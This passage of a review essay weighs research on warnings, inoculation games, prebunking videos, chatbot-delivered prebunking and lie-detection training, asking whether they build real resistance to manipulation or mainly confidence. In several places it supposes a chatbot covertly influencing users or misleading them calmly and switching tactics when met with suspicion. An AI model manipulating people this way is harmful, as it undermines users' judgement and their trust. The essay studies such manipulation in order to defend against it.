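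The last condition, being able to adjust, depends on the circumstances. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) reviews research on the mental processes that watch for errors, which usually help people avoid those errors but can make them more likely under stress, time pressure or distraction. The review is about unwanted thoughts, words and actions more than persuasion, so the parallel is loose. Still, manipulators often create these conditions, and a person who practised spotting tactics in a quiet classroom may be unable to do much about them in a hurried conversation.

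### When warnings help

The simplest form of awareness training is a warning that someone is about to try to persuade you. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined several decades of experiments on such warnings. In each experiment, participants learned that they would soon receive a message opposing their views. Some experiments measured participants' attitudes after the message, and others measured them between the warning and the message. The analysis covered how susceptible people were to persuasion but not how well they thought they would resist it.

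Warnings reduced a message's influence but did not eliminate it. Across 17 studies, people who had received a warning were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who got the same message without one. In seven studies that allowed the comparison, warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message, though the results varied a great deal. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, with 31 people in each group, warned participants were 0.54 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned ones, but 0.85 closer to the message's position than people who had never seen it.

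The effect of a warning also varies widely between situations, which the average doesn't show. In the table, a negative number means the warning made people resist the message, and a positive number means it moved them towards it.

| Attitudes measured | Situation | Studies | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the message | All studies in the main analysis | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message | Topic with immediate consequences for the person | 6 | −0.92 |
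| After the message | Topic with little immediate consequence | 6 | −0.01 |
| After the message | People listed their thoughts first | 3 | −0.64 |
| After the message | People did a distracting task first | 3 | +0.20 |
| Before the message | All studies in the main analysis | 20 | +0.37 |
| Before the message | Expert source | 12 | +0.71 |
| Before the message | Source a peer | 3 | −0.04 |
| Before the message | Topic with immediate consequences for the person | 3 | −0.31 |
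| Before the message | Researchers cancelled the message | 7 | +0.08 |

Four of these effects (−0.01, +0.20, −0.04 and +0.08) could easily be zero.

The six studies that compared more and less important topics are the most informative. Several told students that their university was planning an unwelcome policy, such as a comprehensive exam for final-year students. A warning produced strong resistance when the policy would take effect soon, but had no effect when it was years away. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people resist by thinking of arguments for their own side, which they do only if they care about the topic and have a chance to think. A distracting task between the warning and the message removed the benefit, while listing one's thoughts seemed to increase it. A delay of a few minutes helped in three studies, all on topics that mattered to the participants.

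In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the warning let people notice the attempt, but they resisted only when they also had the motivation and the ability. This is a problem for protecting people from AI manipulation, because much of what they discuss with AI systems matters little to them at the time. If a chatbot covertly tried to influence a user during idle conversation about a subject they barely cared about, the conditions would be close to those in which warnings had no effect.

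A warning can work without being specific, at least when the message follows within minutes. Warnings that revealed only the intention to persuade worked about as well (−0.45) as those that revealed the topic and position but not the intention (−0.42). This is encouraging for general warnings about AI, because users usually can't know in advance what a system will try to make them believe. But Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, while the effects of a course may need to last for months.

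### When warnings backfire

On average, warnings moved people towards the message's position before they heard it. Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's 1965 explanation that people who expect to be persuaded fear looking gullible, even to themselves, so they shift their views early and can then feel that the message barely changed them.

Several findings fit this account. The shift was largest when the warning suggested that resistance would be hopeless, because the source was an expert or earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. It largely disappeared once the researchers cancelled the message, leaving nothing to give in to. Learning that a message existed did not change people's attitudes if they didn't expect to receive it.

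The same experiments tended to combine expert sources, factual topics and supposedly powerful messages, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Few measured people's motives, so Wood and Quinn had to infer the fear of looking gullible from the pattern of results. Politeness may also play a part. In two studies, people moved 0.87 standard deviations towards another person's position when they expected to discuss an unimportant topic with that person, who disagreed with them, compared with 0.29 when they expected to give their answers privately. They moved before any discussion took place. Talking to a chatbot is also a discussion, although people may care less about making a good impression on one.

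The early shift seems to be temporary. McGuire and Millman's participants moved 0.24 standard deviations towards the message before reading it, though that could be due to chance. After reading it, they were neither more nor less persuaded than people who had received no warning, so the warning did no lasting harm but gave no protection. It would be a mistake, then, to build a course on AI manipulation around how irresistible the systems are, because students might prepare to give in rather than to argue.

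Resistance is not always good. The messages in these studies opposed people's beliefs but were not necessarily manipulative, and the people who resisted did so by building up the views they already held. Wood and Quinn found no reliable difference in a warning's effect between messages with strong and weak arguments, though with so few studies they could have missed a real one. A warning may make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

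### A rule for spotting false authorities

A warning against persuasion in general gives people no way to tell which appeals deserve a hearing. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tried to teach students the difference, using advertisements in which an authority recommends a product. They taught students that an authority deserves attention only if he or she is a real expert on the product. By this rule, a cardiologist recommending a heart drug deserves attention, but an actor in a white coat or a cardiologist recommending a car does not.

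In the first experiment, the lesson made advertisements with false authorities less persuasive and advertisements with real authorities more persuasive. If the students had only become more suspicious, both kinds would have become less persuasive. The results therefore suggest that the students got better at telling the two apart, although d′ can't be calculated from ratings of persuasion.

The second experiment makes it less likely that students applied the rule only because they had just read it and could see that the experimenters wanted them to. Their resistance extended to advertisements that the lesson had not used as examples, lasted beyond the session, and appeared outside the laboratory, where they had less reason to connect an advertisement with the lesson. The lesson was just a short written text, and many lessons fail to produce effects that transfer or last in these ways.

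The rule has an advantage that lessons on AI manipulation often lack. Whether a man in a white coat is a doctor is a factual question, and the answer determines whether his recommendation deserves any weight. Few chatbot tactics are as easy to classify. An appeal to fear may be honest if the danger is real, and a one-sided case can consist entirely of true statements.

### Being told and being shown

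Knowing the rule doesn't help people who think only others need it. In a pilot study, Sagarin and colleagues found that students considered others vulnerable to deceptive advertisements but not themselves. This is another instance of the third-person effect. The finding is about perceived resistance, and it suggests overplacement.

The third experiment tested whether correcting this belief would increase resistance. Some students were only told that they were vulnerable. Others first answered questions about an advertisement with a false authority. They then looked back at their answers during the lesson and were told that if they had found the advertisement convincing, it had fooled them. Some employers use the same principle, demonstrated vulnerability, when they send staff simulated phishing emails.

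Telling students that they were vulnerable to manipulation produced no significant resistance, but using their own answers to show them they had been fooled did. Both groups noticed the same amount of manipulative intent in the advertisements.

Finding a statistically significant effect for one treatment but not for another doesn't prove that the two differ, since the results could fall just on either side of the threshold for significance. Telling people may still have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

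The result fits Wilson and Brekke's account well. Both groups met the first condition, noticing. The demonstration probably added the second, a reason to correct, by making the influence personal. It may also have helped with the third, because a student's own favourable answer gave her some evidence of how far the advertisement had moved her. Pronin's research on introspection suggests that she would find an answer she had just written down harder to dismiss than a mere statement, which she could reject because she remembered no influence.

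Other explanations are possible. Students may have been annoyed at being caught out and given every dubious advertisement a low rating. They may also have wanted to avoid looking foolish again, and so rated the advertisements as less persuasive than they found them. Or answering questions about an advertisement may have made them pay more attention to the lesson.

### Scarcity advertisements and the limits of the evidence

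A later study, *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (Coutinho and Sagarin, 2007), bears on the last of these explanations. It examined advertisements that claim, truthfully or not, that a product is about to run out, and compared an untrained control group with three trained groups. The first group saw clear evidence that such advertisements had misled them. The second only learned that some advertisements use scarcity illegitimately. The third learned the same thing and also rated how much a set of advertisements had convinced them, but did not see evidence that they had been misled. The participants then received two rules for telling legitimate from illegitimate scarcity.

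The students who had seen themselves misled were substantially more resistant to illegitimate scarcity claims afterwards. Rating advertisements probably doesn't explain the benefit by itself, because the third group had rated them too. But the students who saw the demonstration also found the advertisements more manipulative, so better recognition might account for some of their resistance. The 2002 experiment separated recognition from resistance more clearly, because its groups differed in resistance despite equal recognition.

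Coutinho and Sagarin extended the finding to a new tactic, which is more useful than repeating the study with the same kind of advertisement. But Sagarin worked on both studies, and both used students, so the second is not an independent replication. Repeating the comparison between telling and showing with an independent team, a larger sample and a plan published in advance would add more than testing another tactic.

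The two studies share some limits. Their participants were students, who may learn a written rule more readily than other adults. The students rated advertisements, and people who call an advertisement unpersuasive may still buy the product. Each experiment used only a few advertisements, so a peculiarity of one or two could have affected the results. An advertisement also can't respond when a reader becomes suspicious, whereas a chatbot can drop a tactic that isn't working and try another. The experiments are some evidence that recognizing manipulation doesn't always mean resisting it, and weaker evidence of how much a demonstration would help against AI.

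The two lines of research also seem to give opposite advice. Wood and Quinn recommend that warnings keep people's attention on the topic and away from the fear of looking gullible, yet the demonstration that worked best made people feel gullible. Feeling gullible may have helped Sagarin and colleagues' students because they had a simple rule that would stop them being fooled again. In the warning studies, participants expecting a powerful message from an expert had no particular means of resisting it, and giving in early was a way to save face.

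Research on prejudice supports this reading. Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021) note that people find it threatening to learn of their own bias and often become defensive. In four experiments with more than 2,500 participants, they told people about bias in ways that made it seem less blameworthy and easier to control. This made people less defensive and more aware of their bias, both immediately and about six months later. Being fooled by a chatbot carries less moral blame than prejudice does, so people may be less defensive about it. Still, a course that shows people they have been fooled should probably also tell them that most people are fooled, and give them something specific to do next time.

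A demonstration can lower people's confidence by showing them a failure, but the rule that follows may raise it again, perhaps higher than their actual resistance justifies. The students' later ratings show that the demonstration and rule together made them less susceptible to these advertisements. The ratings alone can't show whether the students also became less overconfident, because that depends on how well they expected to resist as well as how well they did.

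## Inoculation and prebunking

Psychologists have long studied inoculation, which warns people that someone will try to influence them and then shows them a weakened example of the attempt, along with a refutation. The warning unsettles people, and the refuted example gives them a way to defend themselves. Prebunking is inoculation against misinformation, given before people encounter it. Google has rolled out prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026). At that scale, even a slight effect on confidence would matter.

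### Threat and practice

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He began with beliefs that almost everybody shared, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People rarely have to defend such beliefs, so they may have no arguments ready when someone strongly attacks them. In McGuire's experiments, people who encountered weakened arguments against a belief before the attack held on to it better than people who had read only arguments in its favour or nothing at all (recounted in Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*).

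*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes the two processes behind classical inoculation theory. The warning makes people feel that misinformation could influence them, and this sense of threat motivates them to defend themselves. The refuted example familiarizes them with the manipulator's tactics and lets them practice arguing back.

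Threat of this kind should lower perceived resistance. If inoculation worked as McGuire described, people would expect to move further than before but would actually move less. This would reduce their overconfidence, at least as long as they still felt the threat. In the invented example from the first section, untrained people predicted a shift of 5 points and moved 12. An inoculation that raised their prediction to 8 and cut their actual shift to 9 would reduce the gap between the two from 7 points to 1.

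Practice could instead raise people's confidence in their own resistance, since someone who has just refuted several misleading arguments has some reason to feel capable. Inoculation researchers tend to welcome this. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) treat certainty as one of the things that help people resist persuasion. They mean certainty that a belief is correct, which someone can have while doubting their ability to defend it.

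Modern versions of inoculation may have lost much of the threat. Prebunking videos open with a warning, but their examples are deliberately harmless and funny, and one uses a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In the best-known game, the player spreads the misinformation, so is never fooled by it. People can also accept that misinformation is dangerous but assume its victims are other people, in which case the warning would not change how resistant they think they are.

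Researchers have seldom checked whether inoculation makes people feel threatened, and the results give the theory little support. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports a randomised trial in which a five-day game improved players' recognition of misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. Players' knowledge of how persuasion works helped explain the improvement, but their sense of threat did not. When Maertens and colleagues asked people how motivated they were to defend themselves against misinformation, those who had read an inoculation message a month earlier were no more motivated than a control group, and a second dose made no difference. Threat may still matter in the first minutes after inoculation, or the questions may have measured it badly. But if inoculation now works mostly by teaching, it has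 no built-in protection against overconfidence.

### The Bad News game

*Bad News* is a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. Players start as anonymous internet users and try to build a fake news empire, gaining followers without losing too much credibility. They learn six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. People have played it more than a million times.

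Basol and colleagues ran the first randomised test, in which 96 people played *Bad News* and 102 played *Tetris*. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of 18 invented tweets that used the six techniques, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their confidence in each judgment, on a similar scale. Average reliability ratings fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and 0.09 among *Tetris* players, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Confidence rose by 0.22 points among *Bad News* players and fell by 0.06 among *Tetris* players, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, so the game affected confidence nearly as much as it affected the reliability ratings.

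According to Basol and colleagues, confidence rose only among people who had changed their judgments in the right direction, which would mean the extra confidence was well placed. Among the 128 people whose ratings moved the right way, *Bad News* players gained 0.31 points of confidence relative to *Tetris* players. Among the other 70, the gain was 0.14 points and could have been due to chance. But the second group was small, and the two gains differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, so the data don't show that confidence rose more in the first group.

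A bigger problem is that Basol and colleagues defined the right direction as rating the fake tweets less reliable. A person who had started to distrust everything would also have met that standard. Participants also rated three true tweets, but the paper does not report those ratings, so the results can't show whether people became more confident while wrongly rejecting true news.

Basol and colleagues conclude that the game "boosted confidence in the ability to resist fake news and misinformation", but they asked people how confident they were in each judgment. That question bears on overprecision (being too sure that one's answers are accurate), not on perceived resistance.

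### Prebunking videos

Videos are easier to distribute than games. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and tested them in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each video lasts about a minute and a half and explains one manipulation technique. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten social media posts, each equally likely to use the technique or to be a neutral post on the same subject.

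Participants rated how manipulative and how trustworthy each post was, how willing they would be to share it, and how confident they were in their manipulativeness rating. The table gives the video's effects in standard deviations. For recognition, trust and sharing, the effect is on how well participants separated manipulative posts from neutral ones. For confidence, it is on ratings of the manipulative posts alone.

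| Technique in the video | Recognition | Trust | Sharing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Confidence rose for four of the five videos, but the increases did not closely match the gains in recognition. The video on incoherence produced one of the largest gains in recognition but almost no change in confidence. The video on scapegoating produced the smallest gain in recognition and a larger gain in confidence, and its effects on trust and sharing could have been due to chance. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people were already fairly good at spotting scapegoating. If so, the video mostly made people more confident in a skill they already had,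 which would not be overconfidence if they had underrated that skill before.

In all five experiments, the effect on trust was at most about half the effect on recognition. Standard deviations on different questions are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is consistent with noticing manipulation being different from resisting it. Viewers whose confidence rises as much as their recognition may still trust manipulative posts more than their confidence would suggest.

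Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw a headline and were asked which technique, if any, it used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often. Van der Linden and colleagues later described the gain as 5% to 10%. The overall effect was slightly below the minimum size the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about, although the effect of the video on false dichotomies was above it.

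The YouTube test measured only recognition, typically about 18 hours after people viewed an advertisement that cost five cents a view. Every headline used one of the techniques, so nobody could mistake an honest headline for a manipulative one. The test also had no question about confidence, so it can't show whether confidence grew faster than skill outside the laboratory.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

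Psychologists have disagreed since 2023 about whether the games help people tell manipulative items from honest ones or merely make them more suspicious. Players are justified in being surer of their judgments only if those judgments have improved.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five published studies, four of *Bad News* and one of *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. They chose measures that need fewer assumptions than d′ and c. For discrimination they used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen fake one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

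For response bias they used B″D, which they calculated at each point of the rating scale and then averaged:

B″D = [(1 − T)(1 − F) − TF] / [(1 − T)(1 − F) + TF]

*T* and *F* are the shares of true and fake items, respectively, that a person accepts as true. B″D runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a tendency to judge items fake. (The signs are the reverse of those for c in the first section, where negative values meant suspicion.) Suppose a player accepts 60% of true items and 40% of fake ones before a game, and 50% and 30% afterwards. B″D rises from 0 to 0.4 but d′ barely changes (0.51 to 0.52), so the player accepts fewer fakes only because he has become more sceptical of all items.

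The table shows some of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results. The d′ figures are rough conversions from AUC that assume normal distributions with equal spread (d′ = √2 × z(AUC)). For the 2021 studies, the later figure averages all the tests after the game.

| Group | People | AUC | Approximate d′ | B″D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, players tested inside the game, 2019 | 13,564 | .88 → .91 | 1.7 → 1.9 | −.09 → .04 |
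| *Bad News*, Basol and colleagues | 96 | .73 → .75 | 0.9 → 1.0 | .07 → .24 |
| *Tetris*, Basol and colleagues | 102 | .70 → .71 | 0.7 → 0.8 | .03 → .07 |
| *Bad News*, first 2021 experiment | 58 | .88 → .88 | 1.7 → 1.7 | −.16 → .14 |
| *Bad News*, second 2021 experiment | 54 | .74 → .77 | 0.9 → 1.0 | .05 → .20 |
| *Go Viral!*, second 2021 study | 151 | .86 → .89 | 1.5 → 1.7 | .05 → .21 |
| Control group for *Go Viral!* | 235 | .84 → .86 | 1.4 → 1.5 | .08 → .11 |

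Suspicion rose in every group that played one of the games. Discrimination between true and fake items improved reliably in the 2019 study, but its two true headlines were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Participants had heard both many times, so a game was unlikely to make them doubt either. Discrimination also improved among *Go Viral!* players, but nearly as much in the control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no reliable improvement from *Bad News* when the true items were as obscure as the fake ones.

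The 96 *Bad News* players in the second row are the same people whose confidence rose. After the game, they were more confident in their judgments of fake tweets and more inclined to disbelieve both true and fake tweets, but their ability to tell the two apart had not clearly improved. No other result on inoculation comes as close to showing overconfidence, but the evidence is weak because a test with only three true tweets could easily miss a modest improvement. The players also judged the fake tweets more accurately on average, which would justify some extra confidence in those judgments. Their confidence when they rejected true tweets would be a better test of overconfidence.

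Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the experiment with more true tweets, eight alongside 24 false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 353 participants. Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets, but across all four the game did not make players better at telling true tweets from false ones, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect by about eight to one. The teams dropped the confidence question, so their results don't show whether the game raises confidence without improving this ability.

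*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* presents the inoculation researchers' evidence on the other side. In two large experiments with real examples of misinformation, *Bad News* players became better at telling manipulative items from honest ones, mainly because they trusted the manipulative ones less. Trust in real news fell slightly in the first experiment, while in the second it fell for one set of items and rose for another. This suggests that the choice of true items can decide the result, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also argue about the 2019 study.

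Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both inoculation games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither increased response bias, which here means a general distrust of news.

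In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the analysis but points out that the 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. He warns that any flaw the experiments share would carry over into the combined result, however many people took part. For instance, the test misinformation may have had clear signs of being false that real misinformation lacks. He also cites independent experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which people grew more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. Stafford nevertheless moved back towards thinking that inoculation works.

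The studies may disagree partly because they tested different skills. In the video experiments, people had to distinguish posts that used the technique the video had just explained from neutral posts that avoided it. The manipulative posts did not have to be false. In the studies of *Bad News* that found only increased suspicion, people had to separate true news from false. Someone can get better at spotting a false dichotomy without getting better at spotting a false claim in plain language. A lesson on AI manipulation could have the same limit, since a chatbot can mislead people calmly, without using any technique the lesson covered. People who have taken the lesson may then assume a claim is sound because they see none of those techniques.

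Inoculation does not always make people more suspicious of true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports, from an exploratory check, that people who received an inoculation urging accuracy became slightly better at judging false statements that favour delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgments of true statements stayed practically the same.

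More studies of this kind would help, because many have tested only how people respond to misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found 31 that measured how credible people thought misinformation was but only 12 that measured how well they separated it from real information. Confidence was not among the outcomes it compared. So far, there is fairly strong evidence that videos help people recognize the techniques they teach. The claim that *Bad News* improves judgment of true and false news depends heavily on its developers' data, and independent teams have not confirmed it.

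### How long inoculation lasts

If people's skill faded but their confidence didn't, they would become overconfident even if both had risen together at first. Most studies can't detect this, since 35 of the 42 in that meta-analysis measured effects immediately. Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants, and gave some a second dose, or booster, after about ten days.

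The first experiment measured belief by asking participants to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after seeing a misleading petition that suggests widespread disagreement. Without inoculation, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who first read a message refuting the petition, the estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1%, so the message must have informed them as well as protected them. Compared with the control group, the effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

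People who read the message again after eight days showed an effect of 0.48 standard deviations at the end of the month. That was clearly better than no inoculation, but not reliably better than reading the message once. Rereading greatly improved their memory of the message but did not change their motivation.

The second experiment, with 674 people, tested *Bad News* and measured how reliable people found misleading posts. The game's effect was 0.78 standard deviations immediately afterwards, but after nine days it was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant. After 29 days, Maertens and colleagues found no reliable effect, even among people who had played a booster version. The other three experiments tested a video on emotional language, whose effects could last the month. Across formats, how much people remembered predicted how long the protection lasted, while motivation played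 a minor part.

These experiments tracked belief, reliability ratings, memory and motivation, but not confidence. That gap is a concern because people can easily remember taking a course on manipulation after forgetting what it taught, and that memory alone could make them feel prepared. A booster test might then help more than a repeat lesson, because it would show people how much they had forgotten.

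A field study on Instagram found an effect that lasted much longer. Van der Linden and colleagues showed young adults in Britain a 19-second video about fearmongering, which used the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its weakened example. Between one and ten days later, users could answer a two-option poll on whether another headline was emotionally manipulative. Of 403 people who had watched the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of 403 who had not. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap of about 21 percentage points persisted.

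Such a large lead after such a short video is probably due in part to who answered the poll. Only people who had watched at least half of the video could take part, about 1% of those invited responded, and Instagram's advertising system did not allow proper randomisation. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to watch to the halfway point. The poll also used only one headline, which was manipulative, so the result could reflect greater suspicion of headlines in general rather than a better ability to recognise manipulation.

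Besides recognition, van der Linden and colleagues measured one behaviour, clicking on a link to learn more about inoculation. In the group that had seen the video, 0.31% of views led to a click, compared with 0.11% in the other group. The clicks suggest interest in the subject but are little evidence of whether anyone resisted a manipulative message. The researchers did not measure confidence, which would have been useful because four in ten of the people who had watched the video still got the answer wrong, and some of them may have believed that they could now spot such headlines.

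### Inoculation by chatbot

A chatbot can adapt an inoculation to what a person already thinks, and can make the person do some of the arguing. Two trials published in 2026 tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the larger trial, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Nine in ten talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. The treatment group's material refuted rumours about either voter fraud or faulty voter rolls, while the control group's material covered other aspects of voting.

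The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced a rumour, presented the facts against it and asked for the voter's reaction. One part of the system classified each message from the voter, a second decided whether to move on, and a third wrote the reply. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10.

Linegar and colleagues measured belief in the rumours, which they call "confidence in rumors". Prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and 0.20 points after the election. The articles moved people who had not been prebunked slightly towards the rumours, while people who had been prebunked moved slightly away. The chatbot did not clearly do better than the much cheaper article, but so few people read articles that the trial could have missed a small difference.

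Agreement with rumours on the topic that people had not discussed fell even more, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance to election misinformation. It could also be a shift in response bias, this time towards dismissing claims of electoral wrongdoing in general. All the rumours were false, so the results fit either explanation. Including a few well-documented cases of real electoral misconduct would have helped distinguish between them.

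Szabó and colleagues ran a much smaller trial, with 61 people in the final analysis, and made the chatbot more combative. It pretended at first to hold a misconception about a subject such as binge drinking or dental hygiene, and pushed the participant to refute it. Each participant had four lessons on different subjects: one talking with the chatbot, one reading a supportive essay, one writing refutations, and one with no preparation. Participants rated their certainty about a true claim on a 15-point scale before and after reading a persuasive essay against it.

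Certainty fell by 2.18 points without preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot. Szabó and colleagues found a significant difference between the chatbot and no preparation when they compared the two directly, but an overall test of the four conditions was not significant. In a model that allowed for differences between people and subjects, the chatbot's advantage was 0.32 points, well within the range of chance, so the result is promising at best. In both trials the misleading material was a fixed text, which is easier to prepare for than a chatbot that argues back.

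These ratings measured belief, not perceived resistance. Szabó and colleagues also asked about perceived competence, which is closer to perceived resistance, and the answers did not clearly differ between the chatbot and the other lessons. After the researchers explained at the end that the persuasive essays had been misinformation, participants rated their competence higher than they had during the lessons, even though they had just learned that misleading essays had shaken their certainty. The explanation also reassured them that their original beliefs were right, which may account for the rise. Because the questions were about the lessons as a whole, we can't tell from the answers whether participants expected to do better against the next misleading essay.

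## Training people to detect lies and deepfakes

Lie detection experiments have long recorded both how sure people are of their judgments and how often they are right, so they can show whether a course makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Most people are poor at detecting lies to begin with. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites a meta-analysis of 206 studies in which people were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

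### Training in police methods

For *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong filmed 16 people denying that they had committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer. Some had committed it, while others had done something similar but innocent. Forty observers then judged whether each person was lying. Some had first learned to look for the signs of deception used in the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. The observers as a group couldn't reliably tell liars from truth-tellers. Those with training did worse than those without it, but were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments.

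However, forty observers is a small sample. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Kassin and Fong's result was the worst, a loss in accuracy of 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.30. Another study that used the Reid technique found a gain of 1.26. The 1999 experiment is therefore weak evidence that police methods make people less accurate. Even if they don't, the trained observers' extra confidence would be a problem, because nothing in their performance justified it.

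*He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) compared the judgments of 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario with those of 20 trained and 20 untrained students who saw the same interviews. Each investigator watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 10. Neither training nor experience affected how well people told liars from truth-tellers, but both seemed to make people more likely to judge that a suspect was lying, which is a change in response bias without a change in discrimination. When people can't tell the two apart at all, such a change leaves the number of mistakes the same, but more of the mistakes are about innocent suspects. The investigators were also more confident than either group of students.

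It is less clear that training made investigators overconfident. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, played ten confessions by prison inmates to students and investigators. Five were true, and the inmates had made up the other five for the study.

| Measure | 61 students | 57 investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
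| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Confidence (1–10) | 6.21 | 7.35 |

The 33 investigators with special training in detecting deception and interrogating suspects believed more of the false confessions than their colleagues did, but they were not reliably more confident. Years of experience had no clear relation to confidence either. People who think they can read others may be more likely to join the police, or the job may make everyone in it similarly confident. In a second experiment, participants knew in advance that half the confessions were true. The investigators were no longer biased towards guilt, but they became neither more accurate nor less confident.

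### Confidence and accuracy

*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found that people's confidence barely predicted how accurately they spotted lies. The average correlation was 0.04, which is not reliably different from zero. People who tended to believe what they heard were more confident, whether or not it was true. People were also more confident when they had a closer relationship with the person they were judging. If this extends to machines, users who treat a chatbot as a friend may feel especially sure that they would know if it misled them.

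A later article, *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, argues that whether more confident people are more accurate, which this correlation measures, matters less than whether each person is more accurate when they feel more confident. Suppose Maria and Tom are both right 60% of the time, but Tom is usually more confident. Each might be right 65% of the time when more confident than usual and 55% when less confident, and comparing Maria with Tom would not reveal that difference. The article reports a pattern of this kind, in which people who decided that someone was lying were right more often when their confidence was high.

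Both findings can be true, and neither shows whether people are overconfident. Suppose Tom is right 65% of the time when he feels 90% sure, and 55% of the time when he feels 75% sure. His confidence is a useful guide to which of his judgments to trust, but it is far too high in both cases. A course could raise all his confidence ratings by five points without changing how well they distinguish his correct judgments from his incorrect ones.

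### Valid cues and feedback

A meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues found that lie-detection training improved overall accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, it improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and hardly changed the detection of truths (0.06). On average, the courses did more than make people suspicious, which would have lowered accuracy on truths, although that accuracy fell in three of the 11 studies. Published studies found larger benefits than unpublished ones, which suggests that the true average is somewhat lower. The meta-analysis compared only accuracy, so it can't show whether confidence rose by more than the modest gains justified.

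What the courses taught made a large difference. Those based on the content of a statement, such as how detailed and logically structured it is, improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations. Those based on gestures, facial behaviour and tone of voice improved it by 0.28. One likely reason is that liars and truth-tellers barely differ in how they behave. If a cue differs between them by *d* standard deviations and half of all statements are lies, the best accuracy anyone can reach with that cue alone is:

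best accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

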